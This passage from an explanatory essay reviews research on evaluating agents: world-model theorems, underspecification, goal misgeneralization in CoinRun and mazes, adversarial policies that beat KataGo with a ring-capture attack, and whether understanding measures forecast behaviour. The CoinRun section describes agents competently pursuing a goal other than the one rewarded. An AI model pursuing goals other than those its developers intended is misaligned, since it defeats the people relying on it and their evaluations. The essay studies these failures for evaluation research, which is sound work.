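of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment needs 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities, so the observer gains about a fortieth of a bit for each. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. A perfect score on one task therefore does carry some information about the rules, but very little.

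Harwood and colleagues also call the goals that Richens and colleagues use unnatural, because success at them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. The objection seems fair, since nobody ordinarily wants, for example, a door to open at most 70 times in 100. An agent could be competent at everything its users ask for and still do badly at these goals, and the theorem would then imply nothing about it.

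The goals also require less planning than they seem to. Cifuentes points out that they have no time limit, so after choosing its first step, the agent can wander at random until it has tried the door 100 times. The only skill it needs is judging which alternative is more likely. The theorem also extends to agents that can't see where they are, because an agent with a blank screen would still have to know how often the door opens to choose well. But if the goals referred only to what appears on the blank screen, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the door.

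Agents that act partly at random need a stricter standard. An agent that flips a coin to choose between left and right, then wanders around trying the door, has a 50% chance of success for every k. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5, even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes's version of the theorem for such agents therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5.

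*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate low as goals get longer without limit, at least if its choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Suppose its chance of achieving some goal is 1% below the best possible. If it has to return to the start and achieve that goal 100 times in a row, it will succeed at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as often as the best agent.

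This limits how much precision an evaluator can get by using longer goals, though it doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who assume a fixed maximum depth. Suppose the agent's guaranteed performance on the worn door, relative to the best agent's, drops by 1% with each extra try. The error bound then falls to about 7.6 percentage points at 100 tries, then rises.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying individual transitions instead. Their test offers goals such as "exactly 70 openings" and "exactly 71 openings", and requires the agent to do well only on goals about that one transition. For N tries and a failure rate below 0.5, they prove that

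|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the worn door, the two bounds compare as follows, in percentage points:

| Tries | Failure rate | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The newer bound is much tighter for a nearly perfect agent, but part of it depends only on the failure rate, so more tries can't remove that part. The evaluator also has to know the true probability, or estimate it well, to issue the certificate. That is usually possible in a game or a simulator, but less often in the real world.

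In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took nearly the shortest route to the key and door, but often went in circles on the way to the pen and paper. This shows that one agent can model some parts of a maze well and others poorly. The experiment isn't a demanding check of the certificate, because this agent also planned with an explicit model, and the researchers had used the true probabilities to find where that model was accurate.

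### A model in the choices and a model in the agent

An agent might meet every condition without consulting anything we would call a model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent might hold a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 100, where the entries are "right" up to 69 and "left" from 70 onwards. An observer could extract the door's probability from this table, but the agent could not use it to answer any other question.

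A stored table of answers becomes a less plausible explanation for an agent's success as the range of goals grows. The number of possible goals rises so steeply with depth that no agent could store an answer for each, but an agent could store answers for the small set of goals used in the proof. Testing goals drawn at random from the whole class would therefore give better evidence of a general method than testing only the goals in the proof, although those are enough to extract the probabilities.

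The model an observer extracts also depends on what the observer assumes. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever an agent clearly falls short on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would look competent. Agent C, for example, would play perfectly in a world where the red key opens every door. An observer who assumed that C was competent would attribute that false rule to it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. The observer decides what counts as the agent's goal, and a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

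Richens and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who assumes only that the agent chooses well given its beliefs can use the same questions to find out what those beliefs are, even if they are wrong. An agent that thinks the worn door opens 40% of the time would switch near k = 40, and an evaluator who knows the true figure is 70% would have found a specific mistake. A switch in the wrong place doesn't prove that the agent has a false belief, though, because it might choose badly for other reasons, such as a planning error.

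## Predicting what an agent will do in new conditions

Few agents come close to the standard that the theorems on broad success require. More often, an agent has done well in testing and someone has to predict what it will do when conditions change. Agents with the same score can fail in different ways, so a good prediction depends on knowing how the agent succeeded.

All four key-and-door agents win the practice level, where the frame is red and the red key is nearer. This table shows what each would do in three other versions of it:

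| Change | A: fixed moves | B: nearer key | C: red key | D: matching key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts across the room, nearer the blue key | Makes its old moves from the wrong square and picks up nothing | Tries the blue key in the red door | Opens the door | Opens the door |
| Frame is green, with a green key in a far corner | Tries the red key | Tries the red key | Tries the red key | Opens the door with the green key |
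| Red key is missing | Arrives at the door with no key | Tries the blue key in the red door | Leaves the blue key alone | Leaves the blue key alone |

No agent can open the door in the last version, so all four get the same score. But B carries the wrong key to the door and turns it, which would matter more than the score if a wrong key jammed the lock. The same row also shows a limit of such forecasts. We know which key C and D look for, but their strategies don't determine what they do when it isn't there.

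Such predictions can be quite specific. Someone who knew that a Pong agent followed its opponent's paddle could have predicted that its performance would collapse in HackAtari's version with a lazy opponent, even though its scores on the original game showed no sign of this weakness.

### Equal scores from the same training

Even agents from a single training procedure can differ in this way. The problem got its usual name from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

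Their best-known example uses image classifiers, not agents. They trained 50 networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The only difference was the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting connections. They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered copies:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
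|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones, partly because the networks' scores on ordinary images were so close together.

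If every network had learned the same misleading pattern from the photographs, all 50 should have failed in the same way. They didn't, so the training data must have determined only part of their behaviour, and the seed determined the rest. Testing one network is therefore weaker evidence about another from the same procedure than we would expect from their matching scores.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in other fields. For example, they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models did about equally well on British patients' data, but the rank correlation between their performance on that group and on a "non-British" group was only 0.135. These models are old, so the results don't show how much today's agents vary, but they do show that models with similar test scores can still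 differ greatly.

### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

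How often an agent misses the coin is hard to interpret because the coin often lies in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues used a similar control, working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if it had only touched it by accident, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

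The agent could jump, dodge and cross the level as well as before, so it had learned a good deal about the transition rule. But it had learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a failure of *capability*, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

They propose a likelihood ratio to tell the two apart from behaviour alone:

P(path | the agent is pursuing some goal) / P(path | the agent is only reacting to what is in front of it)

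In a small grid world, they applied this to scripted paths. Starting from equal odds, a path to the goal's true position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent with a goal, and so did a path to the goal's old position. A path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The method can therefore detect an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. However, it becomes impractical in large environments because the evaluator has to consider every possible goal.

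Working out which wrong goal an agent has takes further tests. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The agent also had a *critic*, a part that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

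Sometimes an agent's training gives no reason to prefer one forecast over another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They trained another agent to collect keys and open chests, with a reward for each chest, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

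More varied training can fix the problem, but how much variety an agent needs depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, however, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese was spread over quite a large region in training.

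Evidence that an agent knows how its environment works therefore doesn't show what goal it will pursue. The theorem about many goals doesn't help here, since it assumes that the agent adopts whatever goal the evaluator gives it. Asking the agent what counts as success wouldn't be enough, because it could know the goal rule and pursue something else, just as an employee can know what earns a bonus and not care about it. An agent's knowledge of the transition rule mostly helps predict how effectively it will pursue its goal. If an agent has the wrong goal, competence lets it reach that goal instead of falling into the lava.

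### A gap in superhuman play

An agent can also have the right goal and the right rules and still misjudge how well it is doing. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching ahead under the real rules and using a neural network to judge the positions it reaches.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. More search doesn't reliably prevent this, since the attack can succeed even at 10 million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to win this way without a computer's help.

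People can easily learn to defend against the attack, so it looked easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. Each repaired version usually beat the attacks it had practised against, so the researchers trained new attackers:

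| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, practised on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Same version, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is already superhuman with 64 search steps per move. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences between them seem subtle to people and don't make the attacks harder to defend against, but KataGo's training on one kind of ring evidently didn't carry over well to others.

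In their third attempt at a fix, the researchers built a program around a different type of network, but it had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges. The taxi networks trained only on efficient routes failed on detours for a similar reason.

One of the new attacks exploited the rule against repeating an earlier position and did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one in return, but the rule made that capture illegal. Its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so KataGo lost despite having the relevant information.

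A player's average results predict how it will do against similar opponents, but they are a poor guide to how it will do against one that searches for its worst positions. In this case, an extremely strong record hid a weakness that an amateur could understand.

### Learning to switch after a rule changes

When someone rewires the door in the key-and-door game, the important question is how soon an agent tries the other key. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) studies whether rewarding success teaches an agent to make this switch.

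In their game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the agent has two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. With probability v, the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key looks the same in both cases. After k failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

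π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

If v is 5%, this probability rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. An agent with one attempt left wins with probability π if it uses the hammer and 0.8 × (1 − π) if it uses the key. The hammer is better once π exceeds 44%, so the agent should switch to it after two failures.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with probability π(k). The models learned to switch at almost the same rates, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward them for getting out in time. This moved both rates closer to the best policy, to 10% after one failure and 77% after two, although we might have expected the models to keep trying the key for longer, since it usually works.

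This depended on the models already switching often enough for the reward to reinforce it. When the researchers made early switches rarer in the scripted games, many models never learned to switch. With a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. With a switch in 1 in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did, and training made switching even rarer. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some but not all.

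The reason lies in how the training algorithm works. It has the model attempt each puzzle several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. A group in which every attempt fails teaches nothing. The researchers therefore counted

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ], summed over all groups

where N is the number of attempts in a group and q is the chance that a single attempt switches at the right time and wins. They could calculate this before the reinforcement learning began. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did.

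Larger groups did worse because each run contained fewer of them. A run of 102,400 attempts contains 400 groups of 256, and only about 20 of those involve a changed rule. Even if all 20 included a successful switch, the total would be well below 35. The agent learned in only 1 of 10 such runs. When the researchers showed it the same 400 puzzles eight times, it learned in all 10 runs.

A model that never learns to switch can still have a good average score, because the rule changes in only 5% of puzzles. The score is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do after a change. The count, made before training, is a fairly good guide, but only to the average behavior of a set of runs. Near the threshold, two runs with the same settings can have opposite outcomes, so an evaluator still has to test the particular agent.

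The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, at 85 million parameters. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method; lower learning rates, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, a larger open model, because it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly due to invalid replies.

### Do measures of understanding forecast better than scores?

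These cases suggest that knowing how an agent succeeds should improve predictions of what it will do. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same agents' original scores, understanding, and later performance in new conditions. Few studies have done so, even in 2025 and 2026, and the best of them concern small networks or single answers instead of agents.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success at this kind of prediction. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks on tasks that more than one rule could solve. The networks had perfect accuracy on data like their training data, so their scores couldn't predict which rule each would follow on unfamiliar data, but patterns in their internal activity, recorded only on familiar data, did predict it. Removing some of these patterns showed that they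 had been suppressing the rule they predicted, so a measurement can be useful for forecasting even if it doesn't explain how the network works.

In a smaller example, all three taxi networks almost always chose legal turns, but only the one with by far the best consistency scores could handle detours.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model judges whether a price falls within a range. The researchers located the part of the model's activity that carries the result of this comparison. For each new question, they copied that activity into the model as it processed questions it had already answered correctly, then checked whether it gave the expected answer. If it did, the model was probably using its usual method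 on the new question.

The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they changed the currency format, this method scored 0.86 and the model's own confidence scored 0.63. The method scored highest in 8 of 10 tests with altered questions. But it requires researchers to know the model's mechanism in advance, and it had little advantage on general-knowledge questions, where they knew only part of the mechanism. The study compared the method with the model's confidence in each answer, but not with an overall score.

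The Othello experiments by Vafa and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, and they favour the plain score. The researchers measured whether ten networks respected and distinguished boards, then trained them on three new tasks, such as predicting which player had more discs along the edges. Correlations calculated from their published tables, between a summary of these measures and accuracy on the new tasks, are negative, so networks with higher summary scores did worse. The researchers conclude the opposite, but they report only the sizes of the correlations (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), not their signs.

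One untrained network with an extreme summary score accounts for much of the 0.96, but without it the correlations are still between about −0.4 and −0.6. Among the five networks that had first learned to predict moves, the correlation between the share of legal moves and accuracy on the new tasks was between 0.93 and 0.98. Five networks are too few to establish much, especially since three of them have the same share of legal moves, 99.9%. Still, these results don't support the claim that the understanding measure predicts transfer better than the share of legal moves does.

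For agents, the most informative experiment is by Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They trained a language model to predict what it would observe after each action, and tested whether this helped it to do household tasks in a text game. In one version they rewarded it for predicting the true observation, and in another for predicting an observation taken from a different moment. In a third, they decided each reward by a coin flip. These are the results in percent, with and without a list of allowed actions to choose from:

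| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks done in one attempt, with list | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, with list | Same, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 74.1 |

The model trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained one but completed three times as many tasks. Without the list, the trained model that predicted best completed the fewest tasks of the three. All of the training made the model compare more possible actions and repeat itself less, which probably explains most of the improvement. The experiment has one weakness as a test of understanding, which is that a model that has learned to write down the wrong observation may still have the right information and use it when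 it acts.

Other studies measure both understanding and success but don't test the agents in new conditions. *Dyna-Think* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.32 between how accurately an agent predicts and whether it succeeds, with both measured on the same tasks. The lowest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in success.

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt tasks in text games and then answer questions about the rooms, doors and keys. When the agents could see their full history, GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks (69%) but had the lowest quiz score (50%), while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest (34%) and had the highest quiz score (59%). However, "can't be answered" counted as correct when an agent hadn't seen the evidence for an answer, so Qwen may have gained by exploring less. The survey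 *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes from such results that prediction accuracy and usefulness for a task aren't interchangeable. That seems right, but it doesn't show which of the two better forecasts what an agent will do in new conditions.

Original scores can also be poor predictors. Across the seven agents that Li and colleagues compared on Learn2Play Bench, the speed of improvement on unchanging games had a correlation of about −0.4 with the speed of improvement on changing ones, though with so few agents this could easily be chance. Individual cases can be more persuasive. In the replay study, Opus 4.7's false theory about clicking predicted its failure on the second level of KA59 much better than its decent action count on the first level did.

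A convincing study would train or collect many agents with a wide range of scores, measure their understanding, and then test them in new conditions. It would estimate how much the understanding measure improves predictions of the new results beyond what the original score predicts. The new conditions would have to differ from those used to measure understanding. Otherwise, a high correlation might show only that agents get similar results on similar tests.
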